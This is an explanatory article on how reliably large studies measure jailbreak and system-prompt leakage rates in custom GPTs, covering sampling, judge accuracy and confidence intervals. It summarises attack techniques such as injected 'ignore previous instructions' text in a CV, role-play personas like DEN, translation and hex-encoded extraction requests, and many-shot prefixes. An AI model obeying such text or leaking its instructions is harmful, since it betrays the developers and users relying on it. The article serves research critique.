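# How reliable are large-scale measurements of AI vulnerability? Sampling, ground truth and statistics in jailbreak studies

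## How a percentage of vulnerable AI applications is produced

A language-model application is a program that sends its users' text to a large language model and uses the reply, such as a customer-service chatbot, a homework tutor or an assistant that reads and answers email. Security researchers test these applications in bulk and usually publish the result as a percentage, for example that 95% reveal their hidden instructions or that 40% break their rules when attacked. The percentage depends on which applications the researchers found, how often they attacked each one, who decided whether an attack had worked, and how far they generalized beyond the applications they tested.

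### Applications and the attacks on them

The application runs on a base model, a general-purpose language model that one company trains and many developers rent. The developer adds a system prompt, plain-language instructions that the model receives before the user's input, such as "You are a helpful financial assistant" (NIST, 2025). Many developers also give the model files to consult and tools such as web search. Custom GPTs, which developers publish in OpenAI's GPT Store, have all these parts. OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists instructions, uploaded knowledge files, built-in capabilities and connections to outside services.

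The instructions, the files and the user's words all reach the model as text, and most attacks exploit this. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no built-in boundary between instructions to follow and data to read. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Untrusted text that overrides the developer's instructions in this way is called prompt injection. NIST calls it indirect when the text arrives in a document or web page, as here, and direct when the user types it.

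NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get round restrictions on what the model will output. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a rude limerick about its user's cooking, but write it when asked to play a pirate who insults everyone's cooking. System-prompt leakage is the disclosure of the model's hidden instructions. A recipe assistant might print its system prompt, including an instruction to favour a sponsor's olive oil, when a user asks it to repeat everything above the first message. One attack can enable another, since people often extract a system prompt by injecting an instruction, but a count of leaks does not measure jailbreaks.

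### One percentage, step by step

Suppose a team tests 200 custom GPTs, gets 190 to reveal their system prompts, and reports that 95% of custom GPTs leak their prompts. Every real study of this kind follows the same steps.

The team has to define its population. "Custom GPTs" could mean all those ever built, the public ones in the store, or the ones people actually use, and the prevalence of leakage (the share of the population with the weakness) may differ among these groups. The definition also needs a date, because both the available GPTs and their base models change. According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and OpenAI is retiring the existing ones. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same jailbreak prompts against three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The average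 success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

Next the team needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws its sample. Anything missing from the list cannot be selected, and statisticians call the resulting distortion coverage error. Shen and colleagues gathered jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets. In the general-purpose forums, they identified jailbreaks by tags such as "Jailbreak", so the study left out untagged ones posted there.

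Sampling adds further error. A random sample differs from the population's true share only by chance, but other ways of sampling can bias the result. To represent 11 large families of related jailbreak prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random. These had an average success rate of 68.5% on the March version of GPT-3.5. Another 129 prompts, drawn at random from the smaller families, averaged 64.4%. The second test showed that the choice of families mattered little here.

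The team then sends each application a probe, a message meant to expose the vulnerability. A weak probe misses vulnerabilities that a determined attacker would find. A probe can also ask for something the application is allowed to provide. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly acceptable in two. In the original comparison, models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the 160 prompts without a jailbreak, and some of these failures were surely just helpful answers to acceptable requests.

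Some applications time out, go offline or hit usage limits while responses are being collected, and the ones that fail to answer may differ from the rest. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another language model, then labels each response. The result depends heavily on the criterion the judge applies. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it answered the forbidden question, so a reply that explained what a botnet is without giving the steps for building one counted as a failure. In the leakage study, the difficult case is a model that makes up plausible instructions, because a judge that has never seen the real system prompt may well label them a leak.

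The last step is to calculate the percentage, which depends on what is counted. If the team probed each GPT several times, it must choose between the share of single attempts that worked and the share of GPTs that gave way at least once, which is usually higher. Attack success rate (ASR) normally means the share of attack goals, or of tested systems, for which the judge found a success, so an ASR without its unit is hard to interpret. Readers can sometimes infer the unit from the published numbers. Shen and colleagues put 30 questions about fraud to GPT-3.5 without any jailbreak and report a success rate of 0.007. One success in 30 questions would give 0.033, but one in 150 responses gives 0.007, which fits their practice of asking every question five times. Their denominator therefore appears to be responses.

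The denominator also depends on how the team treats GPTs that don't respond. If 40 further GPTs were in the sample but offline, the 190 leaks are 95% of the 200 GPTs that answered and 79% of the 240 drawn. Finally, the team generalises from the GPTs it counted to all custom GPTs, a step it has to justify with an argument.

### Of those tested, of all in the store, unsafe

The distinctions that Chouldechova and colleagues draw for comparisons between attack success rates also apply to a single percentage. "The judge labelled 190 of the 200 tested GPTs as leaking" is a descriptive claim, and its truth doesn't depend on how the team chose the 200. "95% of the GPTs in the store leak" is an inferential claim. It uses the estimate from the sample to draw a conclusion about the estimand, the exact population quantity being estimated. "Custom GPTs are unsafe" is an evaluative claim, and supporting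 it requires a further argument that the estimand captures what people mean by safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The two numbers are indisputable as a record of the trial, but whether other patients would fare the same is an inference, and whether the treatment is "superior" also depends on side effects and cost. A precise measurement can also be irrelevant. They imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", a criterion that anyone could apply perfectly but that has nothing to do with safety.

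For leakage, the evaluative step is contentious. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a prominent list of security risks, attributes the real risk to developers putting sensitive content such as passwords in the system prompt and relying on the model to enforce permissions that ordinary software should enforce, rather than to disclosure of the prompt itself. Yet the recipe assistant with its olive oil and a banking chatbot with its database credentials each add one to the team's count of 190. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that the 2026 edition renamed the category "hidden context exposure" and widened it to any hidden context that an attacker can read back, so a study that adopts the new definition has a different estimand.

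An inferential claim can be wrong because of sampling error or bias. A different random sample of 200 GPTs would have given a slightly different percentage, and this variation is sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many GPTs would halve it. Bias shifts every sample's percentage in the same direction, and a larger sample does not reduce it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that labels every response positive, so the measured rate is 100% regardless of the true rate or the number of responses.

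### Measuring the judge

Real judges are better than that, and researchers measure how much better by comparing a judge's labels with ground truth, usually labels from people. This table shows invented results for 200 responses to an attack, each labelled both by people and by an automatic judge.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Judge: failure | 4 | 144 | 148 |
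| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true successes that the judge catches: 36 of 40, or 90%. Specificity is the share of true failures that it correctly labels as failures: 144 of 160, also 90%. Precision runs the other way, starting from the judge's positive labels and asking how many are right: 36 of 52, or 69%. The judge's own total, 52 of 200, gives an apparent prevalence of 26%, although the true figure is 20%. Lee and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both derive the general relation:

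$$\text{expected apparent prevalence} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the true prevalence. Here that is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The second term dominates when the weakness is rare. Keep the same judge and let only 10 of the 200 responses be true successes. It catches 9 of them, adds 19 false alarms and turns a prevalence of 5% into 14%, while its precision drops to 32%. As Lee and colleagues show, an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones; for this judge the changeover comes at 50%. Anyone who knows its sensitivity and specificity can reverse the formula and correct the estimate.

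Many papers summarise a judge by its agreement with people, here 180 of 200, or 90%. That flatters a judge whenever one label is common, since a judge that answered "failure" every time would still reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. The chance agreement $p_e$ is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own overall rate. Both would pick "success" with probability 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.052 and "failure" with probability 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.592, so $p_e$ is 0.644. Kappa is then 0.256 / 0.356, or 0.72. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It also depends on prevalence, and falls to 0.43 in the 5% example even though agreement is still 90%.

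None of these summaries can replace the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the systems under test. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems have the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes more false positives on one system and more false negatives on the other, the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. Shen and colleagues report excellent agreement among three labellers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, but the labellers were deciding whether 400 collected prompts were jailbreaks, so the figure is not evidence about the labels on the models' responses.

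### A confidence interval for 190 in 200

Sampling error, unlike judge error, follows from the counts alone, provided that the sample is random. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 such samples. The textbook version adds and subtracts the same margin on either side of the observed share and works badly near 0% and 100%, where many security results lie. If all 200 GPTs leaked, it would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

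$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the invented study, $\hat{p}$ is 0.95 and $n$ is 200. The centre of the interval is (0.95 + 0.0096) / 1.0192 = 0.9415, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.01617 / 1.0192 = 0.0311. The interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%, so it extends further below 95% than above it. If 760 of 800 GPTs had leaked, the interval would narrow to between 93.3% and 96.3%.

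The calculation assumes that the team drew its GPTs at random and independently from the population it names, and that every label is correct. If one developer built 50 of the 200 GPTs from a single template, the sample holds less information than its size suggests, and the interval is too narrow. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance. If the list the team sampled from missed obscure GPTs, the interval describes only the listed ones. The interval also doesn't account for a later change of base model.

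Judge error can put the true prevalence outside the interval. Suppose the judge catches every real leak but also labels half of the non-leaking GPTs as leaks. If the true prevalence is 90%, the expected apparent prevalence is 95%, and the interval's lower end is already above 90%. If the team tests 10,000 GPTs and the judge labels 9,500 as leaking, the interval narrows to between 94.6% and 95.4%, but the true prevalence is still 90%.

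## Studies of prompt leakage in custom GPTs and the problem of sampling a store without an index

Like the invented study of 200 custom GPTs, four real studies between 2023 and 2025 tried to make custom GPTs reveal their system prompts. Their headline leakage rates range from 80.2% to 98.8%. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) took most of its targets from an online catalogue. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) targeted the 10,000 most popular GPTs, while *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Xue and colleagues, 2025) chose a mix of popular and obscure ones. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested the GPTs that OpenAI displayed on the store's homepage. A fifth study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI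 Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), covered 14,904 GPTs and measured leakage as one of several weaknesses.

| Study | GPTs selected | Attempts allowed | What counted as a leak | Leaked, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 16 made by OpenAI, 200 from the catalogue allgpts.co | Up to 3 | The desired text appeared within the attempts | 210 of 216 (97.2%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The 10,000 with the most conversations | Three successive levels | A system prompt recovered at any level | 6,920 of 7,706 (89.8%) |
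| Wei and colleagues | 10,000 of 100,000 listed on GPTStore.ai | Up to 10 per phase, then prompts refined by hand | The reply contained OpenAI's standard opening sentence | 9,893 of 10,000 (98.9%, reconstructed) |
| Wu, Wu and Zheng | Top 12 in each of eight store categories | One basic request, repeated an unstated number of times | The GPT output its prompt as instructed | 77 of 96 (80.2%, reconstructed) |

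### Effort and denominators

Wei and colleagues started with plain requests. If these failed ten times, they moved on to disguised ones, such as asking the GPT to spell-check its earlier instructions or translate them into French. These two scripted phases extracted 9,515 and 161 prompts respectively, together 96.8% of the sample. For the remaining 324 GPTs, the researchers refined the attack prompts by hand, based on the replies, and extracted another 217. The three counts add up to 98.9%, and the published 98.8% seems to come from adding rounded percentages. The headline rate therefore includes manual work on individual GPTs, and an attacker who only ran the script would do slightly worse.

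Zhang and colleagues could open only 7,706 of the 10,000 GPTs they selected, and suggest that the creators had deleted the others or made them private. They extracted 6,920 prompts, which is 89.8% of the GPTs they could open and 69.2% of those they selected. The smaller denominator is sensible because nobody can extract a prompt from a GPT that won't open, but the result then describes only the GPTs in the top 10,000 that were still accessible. Most of the prompts, 6,733, came from one direct request. Repeating it added 148, and asking the GPT in English, French and Dutch how to build an exact copy of it added 39.

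The 80.2% of Wu, Wu and Zheng looks like an outlier, but they obtained it with a single basic request. They publish percentages without counts. With 12 GPTs in each category, their eight category rates correspond to 12, 8, 10, 12, 9, 9, 8 and 9 leaks, so the reconstructed total is 77 of 96. That leaves 19 GPTs, which they call "protected" and on which they then tried 12 more elaborate attacks. Every rate they report for those attacks is a whole number of nineteenths, which all but confirms the denominator. Three of them, with the Wilson intervals that follow from the reconstructed counts:

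| Attack on the "protected" GPTs | Published rate | Reconstructed count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised intent | 10.5% | 2 of 19 | 2.9% to 31.4% |
| Hex injection (encoding the request as hexadecimal) | 63.2% | 12 of 19 | 41.0% to 80.9% |
| Many-shot prefix (preceding it with many examples of compliance) | 84.2% | 16 of 19 | 62.4% to 94.5% |

The last two intervals overlap heavily, and the gap between 63.2% and 84.2% is four applications. The 19 are all the protected GPTs on one homepage, but the intervals assume a random sample, so the uncertainty about protected GPTs elsewhere is larger than the intervals show.

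The basic request and the many-shot attack together extracted 93 of the 96 prompts (96.9%), close to the 97.2% that Yu and colleagues report for up to three attempts. Much of the spread among the four headline rates therefore comes from how hard the researchers tried to extract the prompts.

Some of the difference between the two studies may be real. The first request that Zhang and colleagues sent was almost word for word the basic request of Wu, Wu and Zheng, and it worked on 87.4% of a much broader set of GPTs. From March 2024, Zhang and colleagues also tested the 500 most popular GPTs every week, and their success rate there was more than 10 percentage points lower than in the top 10,000. Wu, Wu and Zheng argue that the homepage GPTs are reasonable proxies for the rest because all GPTs consist of the same components. But each developer writes the instructions that contain the defences,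 and developers of popular GPTs seem to have written more defences. Of the 196 GPTs that stayed in the weekly top 500 for 21 weeks, 110 leaked every time, while 36 leaked at first and later stopped. The two studies are still hard to compare closely, because the teams worked more than a year apart and OpenAI changed the base models in between.

### Whether the leaked text was the real prompt

Only the developer and OpenAI can see a GPT's actual instructions. When asked for them, a model can invent a prompt or return a decoy that the developer supplied for this purpose. Some GPTs did use decoys. On 20 March 2024, Zhang and colleagues got the identical reply "You are a GPT. Your name is GPT." from 17 popular GPTs. They treated these replies as failed extractions, but a careless judge could have recorded them as leaks.

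Yu and colleagues describe no check that the extracted prompts are genuine. They mention that some included an instruction to keep the prompt secret, which is mildly reassuring, though a model could make that up too. Zhang and colleagues refer to a validation of their copy-yourself question, but only 39 of their 6,920 extractions came from that question. They describe no validation for the direct requests that produced the rest.

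Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a sentence beginning "You are a 'GPT' – a version of ChatGPT". OpenAI puts this sentence at the start of every GPT's instructions, and some of the attack prompts quote part of it, so its appearance is weak evidence that the developer's own text followed. Yu and colleagues print a truncated reply that would have passed this test, though it contains the standard opening and the GPT's name and breaks off where the developer's instructions should begin. Wei and colleagues recognised that they had no ground truth and ran two further checks.

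In the first, they attacked 500 of the leaking GPTs three times with differently worded prompts and compared the results. For 80.5% of the GPTs, the extracted texts scored above 90% on three measures of similarity. This is good evidence against random invention, because a model that was making up text would be unlikely to produce nearly the same text three times. It doesn't rule out a fixed decoy or show that the text is complete. Wei and colleagues noticed that some GPTs disclosed most of their instructions but withheld the defensive sentences.

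For the second check, the researchers took 50 of the prompts they had extracted by hand, built a "shadow" GPT from each, and put the same questions to the shadow and the original. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning, the answers from shadow and original averaged 0.814, compared with 0.825 for two sets of answers from the same original. But each shadow also had the original's name and description, and two GPTs called "Recipe Helper" will answer cooking questions in much the same way. The researchers report no comparison with shadows built from the name and description alone. Their later results also suggest that a high score doesn't require the exact prompt. For 107 GPTs that never disclosed a prompt, they pieced one together from conversations about what the GPT does, and these reconstructions averaged 0.768, against 0.808 for the originals compared with themselves.

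Of the four studies, only Wu, Wu and Zheng's tests extraction against known prompts. They rebuilt some of the GPTs from the leaked material, so that they knew the exact instructions, and repeated the attacks. They report that the extracted text was accurate but give no match rate. The rebuilt GPTs had no protective wording, so the test doesn't show how often a guarded GPT returns invented text in place of its prompt. A team could measure that by building GPTs with known prompts, giving some of them decoys, and mixing them with the real targets.

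When leak rates are this high, a mediocre judge introduces only limited error. Suppose the criterion used by Wei and colleagues caught every real leak but also accepted half of the replies from GPTs that didn't leak. Their measured rate of 98.9% would then correspond to a true rate of 97.9%. The true rate would fall to 89% only if the criterion accepted nine in ten of those replies.

### A store without an index

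It is harder to say which GPTs the percentages describe, because the GPT Store has no public list of its contents. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) found only about 200 featured or trending GPTs on its homepage in *GPTracker*. Users have to search for the rest by keyword, and *GPTs Window Shopping* (Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar, 2024) notes that each interaction with the search displays just 12 more results. OpenAI has spoken of over three million GPTs, but many are private, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many are public, according to *GPTZoo* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

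Researchers also cannot generate addresses at random, as telephone pollsters do with numbers. A GPT's address contains a nine-character code. If each character can be any digit or upper- or lower-case letter, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ possible codes. Even with three million GPTs in existence, a random guess would find one about once in 4.5 billion tries.

Because the store has no index, researchers build their own sampling frames. To create Beetrove, a public dataset, researchers crawled the web for several days in early 2024 and then collected details from the page of each GPT they had found, 349,000 in all. Hou and colleagues started from GPTs App, a third-party catalogue that combines crawls of the official store, user submissions, search-engine results and social media monitoring. They gathered 810,344 links and had 730,420 GPTs left after removing faulty records and duplicates. The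 GPTracker team used only the official store. Every two weeks they searched it for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the results. If a GPT they already knew was missing from the results, they visited its page to see whether it still existed.

These methods produce very different lists. In late May 2024, GPTZoo held 730,420 GPTs and GPTracker 598,550. In the same month, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 sources and got 119,543, of which 1,776 came from the catalogue that Yu and colleagues had sampled. Each list also leaves out particular kinds of GPT. A search with English words will tend to miss GPTs described in other languages, and a catalogue that accepts submissions favours developers who want publicity.

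GPTracker's list grew from 511,479 GPTs in March 2024 to 755,297 in October, but new GPTs account for only part of the increase. According to the round-by-round totals in the GPTracker repository, the list gained 47,256 GPTs between 3 and 17 July, compared with 8,425 in the previous two weeks. The researchers report that GPT creation had slowed by then, so the search had probably begun to return older GPTs that it had not shown before. The October total is also cumulative and includes 38,908 GPTs that were no longer available.

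Removals are not random either. The GPTracker team looked for misused GPTs, meaning those whose name, description or suggested questions openly broke OpenAI's rules, for example by offering to write malware. A language model scored every GPT, and two researchers reviewed the 3,166 that scored above a threshold. They kept the 2,051 that both considered misused, or 0.27% of the frame. In September 2024 the team reported the 1,804 it had found so far to OpenAI, and 1,316 of those were gone two weeks later. A team that started sampling in October would have found noticeably fewer GPTs that openly broke the rules.

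The 0.27% is best read as a minimum. The researchers chose their threshold using 459 hand-labelled GPTs, and it caught 83% of the misused ones in that sample. But they labelled only GPTs that scored at least 0.5, so the 83% doesn't account for misused GPTs that scored lower. The definition also excludes GPTs that hide their purpose.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all plans, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Koumpouras (2026), in *Το ChatGPT τελειώνει ένα από τα καλύτερα χαρακτηριστικά*, gives the date as 11 December 2026, though OpenAI says arrangements may vary by plan. The leakage rates will then describe a population that no longer exists, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements. OpenAI suggests plugins, which bundle instructions with connected apps, as the replacement. A study of plugins would need a new sampling frame because, according to the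 FAQ, access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

### Applications, conversations and developers

Most listed GPTs have hardly any users. In GPTZoo, 414,720 of the 730,420 had never had a single chat. At the other end, Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily interactions. Zhao and colleagues attribute 33.7% of all recorded conversations to the top 12 GPTs in each category. (They put these at 0.36% of the collection, but 12 per category would be fewer than 100 of 334,348 GPTs, or about 0.03%.)

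With usage this concentrated, the share of GPTs that leak their prompts can differ greatly from the share of conversations that take place with a leaking GPT. Suppose a store has 100,000 GPTs, and the 1,000 most popular have 90% of the conversations. If 78% of those 1,000 leak their prompts, compared with 98% of the other 99,000, then 97.8% of all GPTs in the store leak. But if conversations are spread evenly within each group, only 80% of conversations take place with a GPT that leaks. The first figure describes the store and the second describes what its users encounter, so neither can substitute for the other.

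Testing the top 10,000 GPTs measures neither the share of all GPTs that leak nor the share of use that involves leaky ones, because it leaves out nearly all GPTs and gives the ten-thousandth the same weight as the first. Wei and colleagues did better by sampling from three groups: GPTs with more than 1,000 conversations, with 100 to 1,000, and with fewer than 100. They call the sample balanced, which implies that it has too many popular GPTs, since Zhang and colleagues found that over 80% of listed GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations. The usual correction is to weight each group by its true size, but Wei and colleagues don't report leakage rates by group. The weights could hardly matter, though, because so few GPTs withstood the attacks. If the groups were equal in size and all 107 GPTs that withstood the direct attacks were in one group, 96.8% of that group would still have leaked.

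Developers are a third possible unit. The 2,051 misused GPTs in GPTracker came from 1,634 developers, and the other GPTs in the frame came from 284,614. About 0.57% of developers had made a misused GPT, twice the share of GPTs that were misused. The two shares differ because most of these developers made only one misused GPT, while developers in general averaged between two and three GPTs each. Prolific developers can also distort a count of GPTs. One produced 97 misused GPTs in four hours, all meant to get text past AI detectors. In Beetrove, 10 of the 131,000 developers had published more than 1,000 GPTs each, which is at least 3% of the collection. If they work from templates, the design effect is larger. For prompt leakage, the share of developers is arguably the most relevant figure because the developer owns the text that gets copied, but none of the four teams reports it.

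### Estimating the size of the store

Working out how much of the store a sampling frame covers requires knowing the store's size. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what fraction of a second catch is marked. Two crawls of the store can serve as the two catches.

Suppose one crawl finds 400,000 GPTs, a second finds 300,000, and 100,000 appear in both. A third of the second crawl was already in the first. If the second crawl is representative of the store, the first must have found a third of everything, so the store holds 1.2 million GPTs. In symbols, with crawls of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ and an overlap of $m$:

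$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400{,}000 \times 300{,}000}{100{,}000} = 1{,}200{,}000$$

The method requires that no GPTs appear or disappear between the crawls, that researchers can recognise the same GPT in both, and that a GPT found in one crawl is no more likely to be found in the other. GPTs have unique codes, so they are easy to match. The last condition fails when both crawls favour popular GPTs.

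Suppose the store really holds 2.6 million GPTs, of which 200,000 are popular and 2.4 million are obscure. The first crawl finds 80% of the popular ones (160,000) and 10% of the obscure ones (240,000). The second finds half of the popular ones (100,000) and a twelfth of the obscure ones (200,000). The crawls share 80,000 popular GPTs (80% of 100,000) and 20,000 obscure ones (10% of 200,000). The crawl sizes and the overlap are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 1.2 million, less than half the real total. The estimate is too low because both crawls find popular GPTs at a higher rate than obscure ones, which increases the overlap, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

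The general relation, for large crawls, is

$$\hat{N} \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(p, q)}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are a GPT's chances of appearing in the first and second crawl, and $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are their averages over the whole store. If the same GPTs are easy to find both times, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if the crawls favour different GPTs, for example because one used English search terms and the other Japanese. Turnover between the crawls also raises the estimate, since GPTs that have vanished or newly appeared cannot be in both.

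The catalogue counts published by Wu, Jaff and colleagues show how large the error can be. Their two biggest sources listed 85,377 and 58,546 GPTs. They don't state the overlap, but the combined total of 119,543 distinct GPTs implies that it was between 24,380 and 31,363, depending on whether none or all of the 6,983 entries in the other 11 sources were new. The formula then puts the whole store at between 159,000 and 205,000 GPTs. In the same month, GPTracker's list had 584,971 that were still available, around three times as many. Both catalogues evidently over-represented the same easily found GPTs, and one may have copied from the other.

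## The study of 14,904 custom GPTs: sample, denominators and labels

The largest of the five studies took its sample from Beetrove, one of the crawled lists described above. Researchers at Macquarie University tested custom GPTs for seven weaknesses and concluded that over 95% lack adequate security protection. They posted the study in May 2025 as *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs’ Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* and presented a peer-reviewed version, *Unsafe by Design?*, that October (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025). The later version explains the testing more fully and has longer recommendations, but its results are the same. Both versions give the number of GPTs analysed as 14,904, although the overall rates come from only 4,648 of them.

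### A random sample of early GPTs

Ogundoyin and colleagues drew a random 5% sample of the Beetrove dataset, or 16,717 GPTs. They describe the dataset as holding 349,000 GPTs, but 16,717 is 5% of 334,348, the number in the version that Zhao and colleagues analysed. When Ogundoyin and colleagues returned to the store for up-to-date details, 1,813 of the sampled GPTs (10.8%) were missing or would not open, which left 14,904.

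Developers built the GPTs between November 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers' updated details about them date from February 2025. The sample therefore represents GPTs from the product's first three months that a web crawl found and that were still online about a year later. A sample of 14,904 is large enough even though it is only 5% of the list, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many GPTs are in it. But the sample can't show how GPTs built after January 2024 behave.

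A script then opened GPTs in a browser and sent them seven fixed messages. One asked for the system prompt. The others asked for bomb-making stories from a fictional grandfather, a list of piracy websites, a promise to act as an unrestricted AI called DEN ("Do Everything Now"), a phishing email, a manipulative message to an employee, and code that records keystrokes. The researchers recorded each response as 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not vulnerable. They mention no repeated attempts, so the success rates are apparently based on one attempt per message on each GPT.

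### The 4,648 GPTs behind the rates

The store has seven named subject categories, such as Writing and Programming, and a category called "Other". Many GPTs have no category, and the researchers group these as "None". They report results for every GPT in the seven named categories, but they considered only 200 GPTs from each of "Other" and "None": the 100 most popular, the 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random. They state this limit in one sentence of their methods and leave it out of the abstract.

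Ogundoyin and colleagues report that 868 Lifestyle GPTs, or 91.66%, leaked their system prompts. Dividing the count by the percentage implies a total of 947 Lifestyle GPTs. The same calculation gives 913 in Education, 769 in Productivity, 578 in Research & Analysis, 465 in Writing, 384 in Programming and 192 in DALL·E (image generation). These add up to 4,248, and the researchers' bar chart of category sizes shows the same seven numbers.

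Across the seven categories, 3,947 GPTs leaked. Another 186 leaked in "None" and 185 in "Other". The reconstructed overall rate is

$$\frac{3{,}947 + 186 + 185}{4{,}248 + 200 + 200} = \frac{4{,}318}{4{,}648} = 92.90\%$$

which is the published figure to the second decimal. The same sum gives 3,722 of 4,648, or 80.08%, for the social engineering message, and it also reproduces the published rates for role-play, the piracy list and DEN.

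The researchers give no counts for "None" and "Other" on phishing and malware code, but the overall rates show how many GPTs complied. Only one whole number out of 4,648 rounds to each rate: 4,240 for phishing and 3,229 for malware. So 375 of the 400 GPTs must have complied for phishing, and 315 for malware.

The reconstruction also shows a typo in the count of Education GPTs. The researchers report that 471 of them, or 53.78%, supplied the piracy list, but 471 of 913 is 51.59%. The count should be 491, which matches the reported 53.78% and is the only value that gives the published overall rate of 51.38%.

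The published rates exclude the other 10,256 GPTs, and it is unclear whether the script also sent them the messages. Ogundoyin and colleagues write that they automated interactions with all 14,904 GPTs, but also that OpenAI limited their two accounts to a combined 100 prompts every three hours. At that rate, sending seven messages to each of 14,904 GPTs would take 130 days running continuously, compared with 41 days for 4,648.

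### Weighting by category size

The 4,648 pooled GPTs don't reflect the makeup of the full sample, because the researchers cut the two largest categories, "None" and "Other", to 200 GPTs each. Their bar chart shows 6,037 GPTs in "None" and 4,019 in "Other", but its nine bars add up to 14,304, which is 600 short of the stated total. The true figure for "None" is probably 6,637, which would make it 44.5% of the sample, close to its 45.6% share of Beetrove. "None" and "Other" would then make up 71.5% of the 14,904 GPTs but only 8.6% of those used to calculate the overall rates.

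The remedy is to calculate a rate for each category, or stratum, and weight it by the category's real size:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat{p}_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of GPTs in category $h$, $N$ is the total and $\hat{p}_h$ is the observed rate in the category. The seven named categories can stand together as one group, because the researchers used every GPT in them. For the social engineering message, the rates are 82.5% in the named categories (3,503 of 4,248), 53.5% in "Other" and 56.0% in "None":

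$$0.285 \times 82.5\% + 0.270 \times 53.5\% + 0.445 \times 56.0\% = 62.9\%$$

The published 80.08% is 17 percentage points higher. The guess about the missing 600 GPTs has little effect on the correction. The result is 63.2% with the printed 6,037 for "None", and 62.8% with the category sizes that Zhao and colleagues published for all of Beetrove.

Leakage hardly moves, because GPTs in every category leak at similar rates. In this table everything except the published rates is a reconstruction.

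| Message | Published overall rate | Count out of 4,648 | Weighted by category size | Range allowed by the selection of the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt leakage | 92.90% | 4,318 | 92.8% | 78.0% to 97.8% |
| Role-play | 96.51% | 4,486 | 97.4% | 92.9% to 98.9% |
| Piracy list ("reverse psychology") | 51.38% | 2,388 | 56.5% | 16.0% to 84.8% |
| DEN persona | 5.98% | 278 | 7.9% | 1.9% to 25.8% |
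| Phishing email | 91.22% | 4,240 | 91.9% to 94.1% | 75.7% to 97.3% |
| Social engineering message | 80.08% | 3,722 | 62.9% | 25.0% to 93.8% |
| Malware code | 69.47% | 3,229 | 72.1% to 79.6% | 29.4% to 90.5% |

The weighted rates for phishing and malware are ranges because the published figures don't split the 375 and 315 successes between "None" and "Other".

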